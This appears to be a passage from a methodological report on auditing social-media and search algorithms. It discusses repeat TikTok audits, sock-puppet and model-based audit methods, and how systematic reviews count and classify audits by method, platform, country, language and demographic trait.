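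The other rows are also uncertain. The study's 10% similarity is for two identical accounts running together, and the average across all comparable control accounts was 11%, with a maximum of 28%, but the section on location gives 25–38% for identical control accounts in the United States. If the higher figures are right, the feeds have hardly changed since the first audit. The 36% in the last row probably includes many chance matches, because the list of interests contained broad words such as "fun" and "love", and the program also counted longer hashtags that contained them. For example, it would count the hashtag "education" as an interest in cats because the word contains "cat".

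### Why a repeat audit disagrees

A repeat audit may disagree with the original because the platform has changed. In 2025, TikTok showed far more ads and livestreams than the earlier auditors had encountered. Its videos had changed too, so Mosnar and colleagues had to replace a sports event that Boeker and Urman's bots had followed. A change in the available videos can look like a change in the algorithm. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs the first team's record of recommendations, but auditors often don't publish these records.

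Code from earlier audits sometimes doesn't run. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked a description of its database, which Mosnar and colleagues had to reconstruct, and the link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code didn't work. TikTok's page structure also changed several times during Mosnar and colleagues' study and differed between countries. Broken code makes a finding harder to check, but it isn't evidence that the finding was wrong.

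The original result may also have been weak. Mosnar and colleagues report that some earlier bots watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of the others, which would have signalled the wrong preference to TikTok. That alone could explain why watching longer seemed to have little effect. *Auditing the audits* used a simulated platform resembling Twitter to examine how the number of friends a sock puppet has and the length of its sessions affect an audit's outcome. It concluded that auditors need to choose realistic values for both.

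The best way to tell these causes apart would be to run the original method and the improved one side by side on the current platform. If both gave the new result, the platform would be the likely cause, and if their results differed, the method would be. Mosnar and colleagues changed the code, the method and the date together, largely because they had to, so they can't say how much each contributed. They repeated some scenarios a short time apart and found no significant differences, which makes chance a less likely explanation in those scenarios.

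An audit's result can also become outdated because the audit led the platform to change its system, as may have happened with Google's image results for "CEO". If a repeat search finds more women than the first audit did, that does not show that the first audit was wrong.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to publish the code, the exact settings and every recommendation the agents received. Preparing these takes time, and the code will still break when the website changes, but others can redo the analysis using the saved recommendations. Requesting the agents' records from the platform is also easy, at least where the law gives a right to them, and could reveal missing likes before the auditor draws a conclusion.

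Mosnar and colleagues also call for longitudinal audits, which repeat the same measurements over months or years. These are easiest where everyone sees the same page, as in the 11-month study of Reddit's r/popular feed, *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*. On TikTok, researchers would have to keep repairing their software and replacing banned accounts. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues suggested a permanent "algorithm observatory" for such work, but it would need long-term funding.

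Mosnar and colleagues propose that platforms exempt researchers' bots from bans. But if a company has to know which accounts belong to auditors, it could show those accounts less problematic content than other users see. A regulator might hold the list of auditors' accounts instead, though the company would then have to trust that nobody on it was running a propaganda campaign.

*Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make audits cheaper and easier to repeat. Auditors would use a general model of social media, a simplified description of users, content and the interactions between them, instead of writing a new set of bots for each platform.

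KInIT's *Audit scenario co-creation methods* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who asks how often YouTube's search engine shows false claims about vaccines to people of different ages. The auditor uses a model to choose a representative set of users and writes a scenario that doesn't mention any platform's buttons or menus. Software then translates the scenario into actions on a particular site, runs the agents that perform them, and labels the content they are shown. In principle, someone could run the same scenario on another platform, or on the same one two years later.

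The project built tools for TikTok and YouTube Shorts, both short-video services, so it has not shown that the approach transfers to a search engine or a feed of text. KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) also shows that researchers still help to create the accounts manually, because platforms ask for phone numbers and set puzzles to keep bots out. In the two audits it describes in detail, both on TikTok, a language model labelled each video and the agent followed a fixed rule to watch, like and bookmark videos on the right topic and skip the rest. These audits are evidence that automatic labelling works, but they hardly test whether a general model of users makes agents more realistic.

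The labelling has to be fast, since an agent that pauses on a ten-second video signals interest in it. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, correctly identified the topic of 95–98% of test videos and the stance of 90–100%. However, relying on a commercial model creates a new obstacle to repeating the audit, because OpenAI can withdraw the model.

One of the two audits, *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested whether TikTok obeys the Digital Services Act's ban on profiling minors to target ads at them. The agents posed as minors and adults with the same interests. TikTok appeared to comply for formal ads, which companies buy from it directly. But it strongly matched influencers' promotional videos to the minors' interests, especially when the influencers had not disclosed the advertising.

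KInIT classified the ads in this audit with a smaller model whose weights can be downloaded, so others can run it again. Two people checked 113 of the model's labels, and one judged 90% of them correct and the other 88%. The researchers dropped politics, one of four interests, because both the model and the human checkers had trouble with the videos.

The audit had only eight accounts, one minor and one adult for each interest, and its significance test counted ads instead of accounts. Running several accounts for each combination of age and interest would fix this, but researchers would have to set up more accounts by hand, and TikTok could ban more of them.

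## How systematic reviews find and classify audits

Researchers repeat an audit to test one finding, and write systematic reviews to describe the field as a whole. In a systematic review, they search for studies, select them and label them by a stated procedure that others can repeat. A claim such as "scraping is the most common method" usually comes from such a review. Reviews need checking as much as audits do, because their findings depend on which papers the search returned, which of them the reviewers accepted and which labels they chose.

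The two main reviews of algorithm audits, by Bandy and by Urman and colleagues, both follow PRISMA, a reporting standard that began in the health sciences. Reviewers who use it collect possibly relevant papers, reject some on the title and abstract, read the rest in full, and analyse those that qualify. They report how many papers dropped out at each stage, but they can follow the standard exactly and still reject papers they should have kept.

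### From 506 records to 62 audits

Bandy searched Scopus, a database of academic papers that covers law, economics and journalism as well as computing. A paper had to have the word "study", "experiment", "audit" or "analysis" in its title, abstract or keywords. To count as relevant to auditing, it also had to include a phrase such as "algorithmic bias" in those same places, use the words "algorithm audit" or "algorithmic audit" anywhere in the text, or cite one of three influential papers, including the 2014 proposal by Sandvig and colleagues.

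The citation rule can find audits that never use the word "audit". But it favours later papers, because Sweeney and the first price researchers were publishing in 2012 and 2013 and could not have cited the 2014 proposal.

The search returned 506 records, three of them duplicates. Bandy read the titles and abstracts of the other 503 and kept 87. He added 36 papers from other papers' citations or peer reviewers' recommendations. He then read all 123 papers in full, and 62 qualified.

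The 36 added papers made up 29% of those Bandy read in full, so the search had missed a good deal. Many dated from 2015 or earlier, and he suspects that the search favoured recent work. He doesn't report how many of the 36 were among the 62 papers in the final list, so readers can't tell how much of that list the search alone would have found.

Bandy made all of these decisions alone. The 416 rejections based on title and abstract were the riskiest, because no second reader checked them and the review doesn't list them.

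### How far coders agree

Bandy sorted the 62 studies into his four types of problem behaviour. To test whether someone else would sort them the same way, he had a second coder label 12 randomly chosen studies. He measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes choose the same label by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of studies on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

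Kappa in the first round was 0.42, so the coders probably disagreed on four or five of the 12 studies. Bandy's final totals were 29 studies of distortion, 21 of discrimination, 7 of misjudgement and 5 of exploitation. Two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree about 35% of the time. Agreement on 8 of the 12 studies would therefore give a kappa of (0.67 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.49, and agreement on 7 would give about 0.36.

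Bandy and the second coder discussed the differences in their labels, and Bandy revised the scheme and coded all the papers with it. The second coder then labelled another 12 studies and matched Bandy's labels on every one, for a kappa of 1.0.

This is a clear improvement, but 12 studies is a small sample. Coders who would disagree on one study in ten still have a 28% chance of matching on 12 in a row. The second coder had also talked through the scheme with Bandy by then, so someone with only the written definitions might agree less often. The test covered only the type of problem, and Bandy coded each study's method, field and target company by himself.

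### The larger search of 2025

Urman and colleagues expanded Bandy's search. They added phrases about personalization, diversity and recommendation, accepted words such as "agent-based" as signs of an empirical study, and included papers that cited Bandy's review. The 2025 version of their review covers papers published through 2024. They also looked for audits in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian and Mandarin Chinese, but found no empirical ones.

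Urman's search returned 3,590 papers. Screening titles and abstracts left 280 to read in full, and 176 of those qualified. The search was wider than Bandy's and brought in many more irrelevant papers. Urman kept 8% of papers at the title and abstract stage, compared with the 17% Bandy kept at the title stage.

Both reviews report why papers failed after a full reading:

| Reason for rejection | Bandy | Urman and colleagues |
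|---|---|---|
| System not public, or not public-facing | 13 | 50 |
| Only theory or methods | 16 | 20 |
| About users and not the system | 9 | 12 |
| About something other than the algorithm, such as its interface | 12 | 11 |
| About the development of a system | 5 | 1 |
| Overview of research, or a plan for it | 0 | 3 |
| Full text unavailable | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 61 | 104 |

The biggest difference is in the first row, because Urman and colleagues used a narrower definition that covers only systems people can use directly. The other reasons are similar. Under "theory or methods", for example, Bandy rejected a paper by Badami and colleagues that proposed a way to reduce polarization in recommender systems but did not audit one.

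The later review has a better check on its coding, because two authors labelled every study. They agreed on 96% of the labels for method, 90% for type of problem and country, and 80% for language. But simple percentages overstate agreement when one label is much more common than the rest. Three-quarters of the studies examined content in English, so two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on the language more than half the time. The 80% agreement on language therefore corresponds to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.5. The labels for method are more evenly spread, so 96% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.94.

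The method labels are therefore reliable, but the language labels are much less so, even though language is one of the review's main subjects. Urman and colleagues don't say how they settled their disagreements. The three also wrote or co-wrote 17 of the 176 studies, so they were coding some of their own work.

### Checking one list against the other

Both reviews name every study they include, so readers can compare the lists. Of Bandy's 62 studies, 50 appear in the later review and 12 do not. Five of the missing studies tested image-analysis software, four dealt with criminal justice, and one tested a language-processing tool made by Jigsaw, a company in Google's group. The later review's narrower definition explains fairly well why these ten are missing.

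It doesn't explain why the other two studies were dropped, which examined how Facebook explains its ads to users and how YouTube moderates comments. Urman and colleagues write that they checked where their results differed from Bandy's up to 2020, and they attribute the differences to the narrower definition and the broader search. Neither explains dropping a study of Facebook or YouTube.

The later list also has six studies from 2019 or earlier that are missing from Bandy's tables. Two of them are audits of Google News. Bandy discusses both in his text, as evidence that echo chambers are rarer than people feared, but does not count them among the 62.

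Some well-known audits are in neither review. Both leave out Ali and colleagues' experiments with job and housing ads on Facebook, published in 2019, though they include a separate study of political ads by the same lead author. The later review also omits the 2023 audit of YouTube by Haroon and colleagues, which has "auditing" in its title, and Feng and Shah's 2022 audit of image search. All three omitted audits are in English and tested platforms that anyone can use.

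Neither review lists all the papers it rejected, so readers can't tell whether the search missed these papers or the reviewers rejected them. A few omissions would hardly change totals based on 176 studies, but if audits this prominent are missing, less prominent ones probably are too, so the totals are best read as minimums. Comparing the two reviews can't confirm their coverage either, because the second search grew out of the first and is likely to miss the same papers.

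### Four lists of methods

Reviewers also have to decide what to call each method. The table compares the 2014 list with three later ones. Some placements follow from the definitions rather than from an explicit statement. A dash means a list has no suitable category.

| What the auditor does | Sandvig and colleagues | Bandy | Ada Lovelace Institute | Urman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the program | Code audit | Code audit | Code audit | Code audit |
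| Asks users about their experience | Noninvasive user audit | – | User survey | – |
| Sends queries through a programming interface (API) | Scraping audit | Direct scrape | API audit | Non-personalized scrape |
| Collects web pages without simulating a particular user | Scraping audit | Direct scrape | Scraping audit | Non-personalized scrape |
| Simulates users with chosen traits or histories | Sock puppet audit | Sock puppet | Sock-puppet audit | Personalized scrape |
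| Has real people run tests | Crowdsourced audit | Crowdsourcing | Crowd-sourced audit | Crowdsourcing |
| Collects records of people's normal use | Noninvasive user audit | Crowdsourcing | Crowd-sourced audit | Crowdsourcing |
| Tests with the platform's own tools, such as its ad system | – | Carrier puppet | – | Repurposing |
| Experiments on its own users, as the platform | – | – | – | Platform-led study |

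The lists differ partly because they are meant for different readers. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote for regulators, who may have legal powers that academics lack. It separates APIs from scraping because a regulator could compel a company to open more interfaces or build a new one. It also keeps the user survey as a way to get a rough picture of problems that deserve a closer look.

Bandy describes how academics collected their data. He credits all five of his definitions to Sandvig and colleagues, although their list doesn't include the carrier puppet.

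The term "crowdsourcing" has also broadened. Bandy defines it as hiring users to test an algorithm, but he also applies it to Bechmann and Nielbo's study of the news in Danish Facebook users' feeds, which in 2014 would have counted as a noninvasive user audit. He writes that crowdsourced audits avoid scraping's main weakness, that the researcher doesn't randomize or manipulate anything. That is true only if the researcher assigns the testers their tasks, because records of what people happened to see have the same weakness as a scrape.

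### Why the sock puppet lost its name

Urman and colleagues replaced "direct scrape" and "sock puppet" with "non-personalized scrape" and "personalized scrape", which distinguish studies by whether the researchers modelled a user with particular characteristics. The old names refer mainly to the tool. A direct scrape once meant a simple script that requested pages, and a sock puppet meant a program that operated a browser like a person. But modern websites are so complex that auditors increasingly automate a whole browser just to collect the pages, even when they aren't simulating anyone, so readers can tell little about a study's design from its use of an automated browser.

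The same audit can be classified differently depending on the definitions used. Ulloa and colleagues studied eight search engines with automated browsers that typed queries and scrolled down the page, but had no search history and did not represent any particular person. These browsers are sock puppets under Bandy's definition, which covers programs that impersonate a user. They fit the Ada Lovelace Institute's definitions of both a sock puppet audit and a scraping audit, because the latter includes code that clicks and scrolls. On the 2014 list, the label depends on whether the researchers deliberately varied the browsers.

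Urman and colleagues classify a 2021 audit of video search as a non-personalized scrape, even though its title contains the words "virtual agents". Two of them had carried out that audit with Ulloa.

The new labels are an improvement, because a study of what Google shows a newcomer has more in common with a simple scrape than with a study of what YouTube shows a conspiracy theorist. But some audits, such as those whose agents differ only in location, could still go in either category. None of the four lists records whether the auditor assigned traits at random or ran identical agents to measure noise, so counting methods doesn't show how many audits can support a causal claim.

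### Doubtful labels

Bandy's tables give a method for every study, and a few of the labels look wrong.

Bandy lists Raji and Buolamwini's 2019 follow-up to *Gender Shades* as a carrier puppet audit, in which simulated users affect other people. But the follow-up simulated no users, and the photographs it sent to the software affected nobody else. *Gender Shades* used the same photographs in the same way, yet Bandy lists it as a direct scrape.

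He may have been thinking of the changes companies made to their products after the audits. But those changes followed the publicity, not the queries, and if they counted, any audit that persuaded a company to act would be a carrier puppet. The entry also names only Amazon and Kairos as targets, although the audit retested IBM, Microsoft and Face++.

Bandy classifies LinkedIn's experiment with a new ranking of job candidates as a code audit, though he describes it as an A/B test. Urman and colleagues moved it to their platform-led category. Bandy classifies a study by Andreou and colleagues of Facebook's ad explanations as crowdsourcing. Panigutti and colleagues cite the same study as an example of a carrier puppet, and report that its researchers used a browser extension but also ran their own ad campaigns. Bandy gave two labels to three other studies and could have done the same for this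 one.

Bandy's strangest choice is to list two studies of software that predicts reoffending in Minnesota as direct scrapes. He describes them as work on making the predictions more accurate, so it is unclear what scraping they would have involved. They also resemble the papers he rejected as "theory or methods".

These five doubtful cases don't affect the main result, since direct scraping is far more common than any other method. But they matter a great deal for the small categories, because Bandy counts three carrier puppet audits and four code audits, and one study in each group probably belongs elsewhere.

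### Comparing the counts

Some studies use two methods, so Bandy assigns 65 labels to 62 studies, and Urman and colleagues assign 181 to 176. The middle column below shows Bandy's labels for the 50 studies that both reviews include. The percentages are shares of studies, so they can add up to more than 100.

| Method | Bandy, all 62 | Bandy, the 50 shared studies | Urman and colleagues, all 176 |
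|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or non-personalized scrape | 30 (48%) | 22 (44%) | 87 (49%) |
| Sock puppet or personalized scrape | 12 (19%) | 12 (24%) | 48 (27%) |
| Crowdsourcing | 16 (26%) | 15 (30%) | 32 (18%) |
| Carrier puppet or repurposing | 3 (5%) | 2 (4%) | 10 (6%) |
| Code audit | 4 (6%) | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
| Platform-led study | – | – | 3 (2%) |

The definitions account for much of the apparent rise in simulated users and disappearance of code audits between the first and last columns.

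Bandy's review counts four code audits and the later review only one, but this reflects differences in scope and classification rather than a change in research practice. The later review excludes two of Bandy's four because they examined criminal justice software, and it reclassifies a third, the LinkedIn experiment. That leaves a 2018 study of open-source news apps. The later review's wider search found no newer code audit of a public-facing platform, which is unsurprising when companies keep their code secret.

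The narrower definition accounts for nearly half of the apparent rise in the share of studies with simulated users, from 19% to 27%. None of the 12 studies that dropped out had used sock puppets, and removing only the ten that the definition excludes raises the share in Bandy's list to 23%. The rest of the rise is hard to interpret because two other changes affect the share in opposite directions. Adding "agent-based" to the search probably brought in more of these studies, while the new labels moved some automated browsers out of the category.

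The fall in crowdsourcing is more likely to be real. Crowdsourcing was used in 30% of the shared studies and 18% of all studies in the later review. If the labels for the shared studies stayed the same, 17 of the other 126 studies used it, or about 13%. Neither the narrower definition nor the new names would produce this drop, though the change in search terms may have contributed.

### Reviews with a different scope

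Panigutti and colleagues sort audits by purpose instead of method. They wanted to help researchers, auditors and companies apply the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives some of them access to a platform's internal data. A classification based on how outsiders get their data is less useful to people with that access.

They found about 300 studies, chose 40 for full review, and added others from the reference lists. Their table sorts 40 works into four groups:

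- **Risk-uncovering studies** (13) start from a chance observation and draw attention to a harm that nobody had recognized.
- **Reverse engineering studies** (9) vary the inputs to work out which ones influence the system.
- **Interface design studies** (7) examine how buttons, menus and prompts shape what users do, and so what the algorithm learns from them.
- **Risk-measuring studies** (11) estimate how much an algorithm contributes to a known harm.

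Classifying audits by their aim can separate studies that use similar methods. Boeker and Urman used automated accounts to find out which actions influence TikTok's feed, and Hussein and colleagues used them to measure how often YouTube promotes conspiracy theories. Bandy's scheme would call both studies sock puppet audits, but Panigutti and colleagues classify the first as reverse engineering and the second as risk measurement.

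The groups overlap, however. Hussein and colleagues also varied their accounts' age, gender and viewing history to see what difference each made, as a reverse engineering study does. Panigutti and colleagues met to settle borderline cases when choosing papers, but they do not report testing whether two people would sort the papers the same way.

They call their work a narrative review and acknowledge that it is less comprehensive than a systematic one. The narrative format let them include investigative journalism, such as the *Wall Street Journal*'s test of TikTok with automated accounts. Bandy considered only academic papers, which excluded *Machine Bias*, the 2016 report by the news organization ProPublica on software that predicts reoffending. The four groups are a good guide to designing an audit, but their sizes are not evidence of how common each kind is.

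A narrow subject can also change what reviewers count as an audit. In a 2017 review of research on the sharing economy, Dillahunt and colleagues found nine papers on "algorithmic auditing". They used the label, according to Bandy, for papers that described "how algorithms can rule the sharing economy sites", which a paper could do without testing anything.

*A systematic review of algorithm auditing processes to assess bias and risks* (Funda, 2025) also follows PRISMA but is the weakest of these reviews. Funda searched several databases, including the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, JSTOR and arXiv, and reports 467 records. He had 203 left after removing duplicates and rejecting 264 papers on title and abstract. But 467 minus 264 is 203, so these figures imply that there were no duplicates, which would be surprising in a search of overlapping databases.

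Funda found 51 of the 203 papers relevant and chose 22 "exemplar" studies for their methodological strengths and "knowledge synthesis potential". He does not say how many papers he rejected for each reason, and he mentions no second coder in describing his method. Another researcher could not arrive at the same 22 using such criteria. Funda gives two different date ranges for the chosen studies, 2018 to 2025 and 2014 to 2025. At least two of the 22 are literature reviews.

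The larger problem in comparing these reviews is that most of Funda's studies are a different kind of research. For example, Sharma and Wehrheim test for discrimination using "Adult" and "German credit", two standard data sets for trying out machine-learning methods. Bandy would have excluded their study because it doesn't examine a system in public use.

Funda concludes that auditors rely too much on one-off tests, seldom involve the people affected and rarely see their findings lead to corrections. The review's 22 hand-picked papers, some of which audit no working system, can't establish how common these faults are among audits of search engines and social media, though each criticism may be fair.

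## What the reviews count: growth since 2012 and gaps in coverage

Bandy found one algorithm audit from 2012 and 22 from 2019. Urman and colleagues, whose later review runs to the end of 2024, found fewer than five studies a year before 2017, more than 20 a year from 2021, and more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024.

### Studies per year

In the later version of their review, Urman and colleagues show yearly figures only in charts. The first version, *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (2024), covered 128 studies and gives exact totals up to 2022. The later version's reference list includes 36 audits published in 2023 and 35 published in 2024. Added to the totals up to 2022, these account for the 176 studies in the later version.

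| Year | Bandy | Urman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 1 |
| 2013 | 4 | 4 |
| 2014 | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | 3 | 3 |
| 2016 | 2 | 3 |
| 2017 | 8 | 8 |
| 2018 | 14 | 11 |
| 2019 | 22 | 17 |
| 2020 | 7 (part of the year) | 13 |
| 2021 | – | 24 |
| 2022 | – | 20 |
| 2023 | – | 36 |
| 2024 | – | 35 |
| Total | 62 | 176 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. Bandy's figure for 2019 is 22, while the later review's is 17, mainly because the later review leaves out software that the public can't use directly. Joining Bandy's 2019 figure to the later review's 24 for 2021 would wrongly suggest that growth had almost stopped.

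The growth is also uneven. The yearly total fell in 2020 and 2022, jumped in 2023 and then stayed level. Two-fifths of the studies come from the last two years covered. Neither review covers 2025 or 2026.

### Possible causes of the rise

The later review has 12 studies for the five years from 2012 to 2016 and 35 for 2024 alone, about 15 times the earlier yearly average. Academic publishing as a whole grew far too little over these years to explain the increase.

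Research on algorithmic bias and fairness grew much faster than publishing in general. The review's search results give a rough measure of that growth, because only about one in twenty of the papers is an audit and most of the others are on related subjects. The search returned 2,532 papers in October 2023 and 3,590 at the end of 2024, an increase of 42%. The number of audits grew by 38% over those 14 months, about as fast as the literature around it.

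The count could also rise because more researchers use the word "audit", even if their work hasn't changed. Of the 176 studies, none of the 20 from 2012 to 2017 has "audit" or "auditing" in its title, compared with 27 of the 85 from 2018 to 2022 and 15 of the 71 from 2023 and 2024. The word did spread, but the latest increase comes mostly from papers that don't use it in their titles. Those papers may still use it in the text, which the search also covers, so the titles don't rule out that the word's spread explains some of the growth.

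A count of papers that use the word "audit" will include a lot of work that isn't about algorithm auditing. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched six databases in November 2024 for papers in which "audit" or a related word appeared within three words of a term such as "AI" or "algorithmic". They got 4,182 results, many of them duplicates. A search like this can also return papers about accountants who use AI.

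Davis and colleagues searched for audits of how AI systems work together with other components and kept 58 documents. The number rose every year from 2019 to 2024, but nearly two-thirds propose or describe a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues warn that more publications don't mean more mature methods. The two reviews of algorithm audits excluded papers that contained only theory or methods, so proposals don't inflate their counts in the same way.

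The choice of search terms affects the trend as well as the total. The citation rules favour recent papers, especially because Urman and colleagues added Bandy's 2021 review to the works a paper could cite. They partly offset this by adding the papers that Bandy had cited, some of which he had found by hand. The early years are probably still undercounted, which makes the growth look steeper than it was.

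Slow indexing can make counts for recent years too low, because databases take time to add new papers. The reviewers' first search, on 25 October 2023, found 23 audits from that year. The later version of the review includes 36. If audits had come out evenly through the year, the first search should have found about 29, so around six were probably published but not yet in the database. The figure for 2024 may be too low for the same reason.

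Tests of generative AI are probably the largest omission. The review includes only 13, the first from 2023, probably because many go by other names. Contreras's test of 13 image generators, for instance, is called an "automated evaluation" in its title. Davis and colleagues also left out benchmarks that didn't mention auditing.

The review's selection of studies can look arbitrary. It includes a comparison of ChatGPT's and Google's answers to patients' questions about shoulder and elbow replacement, but its search could easily have missed similar medical comparisons. The few studies of generative AI it did find account for about half of the growth between 2022 and 2024. Their number rose from none to eight, while the yearly total rose by 15.

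Researchers also imitate successful work. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter's algorithm, names *Auditing radicalization pathways on YouTube* (2020), by Ribeiro and colleagues, as one of the papers that sparked interest in audits, and says such studies of YouTube then proliferated. The review finds that YouTube audits became more common in 2020.

The increase in auditing is almost certainly real, because the known errors push the trend in both directions and none seems large enough to produce a fifteenfold rise. The exact factor is unreliable, though, because the early counts are so small that a few missed papers would change it a lot.

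### Problems and domains

Discrimination was the subject of 8 of the 12 studies from 2012 to 2016. Distortion, the misleading selection of media, overtook it in 2017. There were 28 studies of distortion in 2023 and another 28 in 2024, close to 80% of the total for those years. Over the whole period, distortion accounts for about 125 of the 176 studies, or 71%.

Urman and colleagues say in *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* that over two-thirds of audits have examined distortion every year since 2018. Their figures put the share just below that in 2018 (7 of 11) and 2022 (13 of 20), but the trend they describe is still right.

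Part of the difference from the first review comes from the definitions. Only 47% of the studies Bandy reviewed were about distortion. The later definition excludes ten of his studies, none of them about distortion, and without those ten the share rises to 56%.

The labels are not entirely consistent either. In the later review, the discrimination category includes a study of how language models write about transgender and non-binary people, while the distortion category includes a study of how image generators depict them. If the reviewers had put all studies of stereotypes under discrimination, distortion's share of recent studies would be somewhat lower.

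Of the 86 studies classed under "distortion" in the first version, 36 dealt with the quality of information, 22 with harmful content, 21 with the distribution of news, 16 with personalization and 12 with filter bubbles (some dealt with more than one). All the audits of harmful content date from 2020 or later. Ten looked at misleading content and eight at conspiracy theories, but only two at hate speech and one at terrorist content. Price discrimination, the subject of the first audit, has received little attention in recent years.

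Bandy suggests that researchers are interested in distortion partly because of an experiment in which biased search rankings raised the number of people who said they would vote for the favoured candidate by 39%. Many audits of search engines cite this experiment, which gives researchers a reason to check whether real rankings favour anybody.

Exploitation and misjudgement have only about half a dozen studies each, and Urman and colleagues say that researchers neglect them. The low counts are partly a result of the review's scope. Its definition excludes criminal justice, which was the subject of three of the seven misjudgement studies in Bandy's earlier review. Misuse of personal data is also harder to see from outside than skewed search results.

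Search is the most common domain, with 78 of the 176 studies, followed by recommendation with 55. The search figure includes search functions within other platforms, such as YouTube's. Comparing the two versions of the review shows how the mix is changing:

| Domain | First version (128 studies) | 2025 version (176 studies) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 62 | 78 | 16 |
| Recommendation | 39 | 55 | 16 |
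| Ad delivery | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Generative AI | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| E-commerce | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Almost half of the studies in the first version were about search, compared with only a third of the 48 added later. A quarter of those 48 were about generative AI, despite the problem with search terms.

Advertising's share of studies, by contrast, fell from 19% in Bandy's 2021 review to 11% in the later one. Bandy had called for more audits of advertising because it is the "economic backbone of large technology companies". All ten studies in the later review that repurpose a platform's own tools are about advertising. They cost money to run, which may have limited the number of advertising audits.

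### Platforms

Google Search appears in 67 studies and YouTube, also owned by Google, in 31. Bing appears in 16, Twitter in 14, Facebook in 13, DuckDuckGo in 10, Yandex in 9, ChatGPT in 7, TikTok in 5, and Instagram and LinkedIn in 2 each. The only platforms from outside Western democracies are Yandex, Baidu, Douyin and Alibaba.

These numbers don't follow the number of users. Convenience is a likely explanation, since researchers can use a search engine without an account but usually need one to see a personal feed. Google's dominance of web search is also a good reason to study it often.

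The count of five TikTok audits is already out of date. Three of the five are from 2024, and more have followed, including *The DSA's Blind Spot* and audits by Mosnar and colleagues, Yan and Wu, and Ibrahim and colleagues. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* used simulated accounts on TikTok before the 2024 American election and on Instagram before the German election of February 2025.

A count of studies also doesn't measure how long their findings remain valid. A platform with five audits is less well covered than the count suggests if some of them are obsolete. Repeated audits of Google are less redundant than they look, because the earlier findings may be out of date.

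### Countries and languages

The United States appears in 100 of the 176 studies, Germany in 24, the United Kingdom in 10, France in 8 and Russia in 7. Another 44 studies have no clear national focus, and two cover the whole European Union or nearly every country where a platform operates. Of the 130 studies that name particular countries, 77% include the United States.

Some of these entries reflect where the auditors' computers were. Urman and colleagues count a country if an audit used network addresses there that could have affected the results. For example, two of them published an audit of video search in 2021 that used English and Russian queries but is listed under Germany, presumably because its servers were there. Such an audit may show what the search engine sends to Germany but not what German users see, since they mostly search in German.

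Large democracies outside the West receive little attention. Brazil appears in five studies and Indonesia in one. India appears in three or four (the review gives both figures), always alongside several other countries. Of the seven studies that include Russia, only one is about Russia alone.

Where the researchers work explains part of this pattern. Authors at American institutions contributed to 96 studies and authors in Germany to 32. But authors in Switzerland, where all three reviewers work, contributed to 15, and none of the 176 studies is about Switzerland. The studies that include Russia had no authors at Russian institutions.

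Urman and colleagues cite an analysis that found a similar pattern at FAccT, a leading conference on the ethics and fairness of computing, where 63% of papers between 2018 and 2022 used only American samples.

The language gap is even wider. English is the language of 132 (75%) of the 175 studies for which language matters, followed by German with 15, Russian with 9 and French with 7. Chinese, Spanish and Italian have 5 each, Arabic has 3 and Japanese has 1. Hindi, with 609 million speakers, has none. The language labels are the review's least reliable, but coding errors are very unlikely to explain the gap between English and German.

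The size of the imbalance depends on the measure. English's share of audits is four times the share of the world's people who speak it (about 18%) and one and a half times its share of web content (about 49%). Spanish is underrepresented by both measures. The number of speakers is the better guide to who might be harmed, while the amount of content is closer to what a search engine has to rank.

### Gender, race and other traits

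Only 46 of the 176 studies examine how an algorithm treats or portrays groups of people. Of these, 38 examine gender, 17 race and 17 age. Five examine socio-economic situation, four nationality, three religion and three sexuality. The review's list of traits does not include caste or disability.

Of the 38 studies of gender, 32 treat it as binary. Sometimes auditors have little choice because the platform's report or the benchmark has only two categories, as with the labour statistics that Kay and colleagues used. Audits that treat gender as binary can still be correct about men and women, but they can't detect unfair treatment of anyone else.

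Twelve of the 38 look at gender and no other trait. Bandy had asked auditors to study combinations of traits, such as race and sex, as *Gender Shades* did.

Eleven of the 17 studies of race cover only the United States, and the racial categories they use are often American. Five studies compare white people with just one other group, either Black or non-white people. These categories would be of limited use in India or Indonesia, where people may face discrimination on different grounds.

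### Why a finding may not carry over

A company can use the same algorithm everywhere and still get different results, because the algorithm can only choose from the material available. Suppose a video site ranks videos about a vaccine by how long people watch them. In English, health agencies may have posted hundreds of videos that could fill the top places. In a language with only a few dozen videos on the subject, most of them misleading, the same rule will probably put misleading ones at the top.

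The software may also work less well in some languages, for instance if moderation tools fail to recognize harmful posts. The review includes one study with Amharic content, by Nigatu and Raji, about online harm on YouTube in languages with few digital resources. An audit in English could not have found the problem that a user describes in the study's title, "I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content Instead".

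Political findings are especially hard to apply to other countries. A tilt toward right-leaning posts in the American two-party system has no exact equivalent in a country with several parties, or in one where the government controls much of the press.

In Twitter's own experiment, the tilt toward the mainstream right appeared in six of seven countries, so generalizing from any one of those six would have given the wrong result for the seventh. AlgorithmWatch also replicated the findings on Facebook ads in Europe. Findings can therefore hold in other countries, but researchers can't tell which ones do without testing them there.

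A finding about how a system works is probably safer to generalize than a percentage. If Facebook's software classifies the images in ads in one country, it may well do so in another, but the share of men who see an ad could be quite different.

### The English-only search

Both reviews searched only for papers in English. This is a problem for Urman and colleagues, who want to measure how far research leans toward English-language content. Many of the English papers they reviewed audit German or Russian content, but a paper written in Portuguese is more likely to audit Portuguese content, so missing such papers would probably make the English share look too high.

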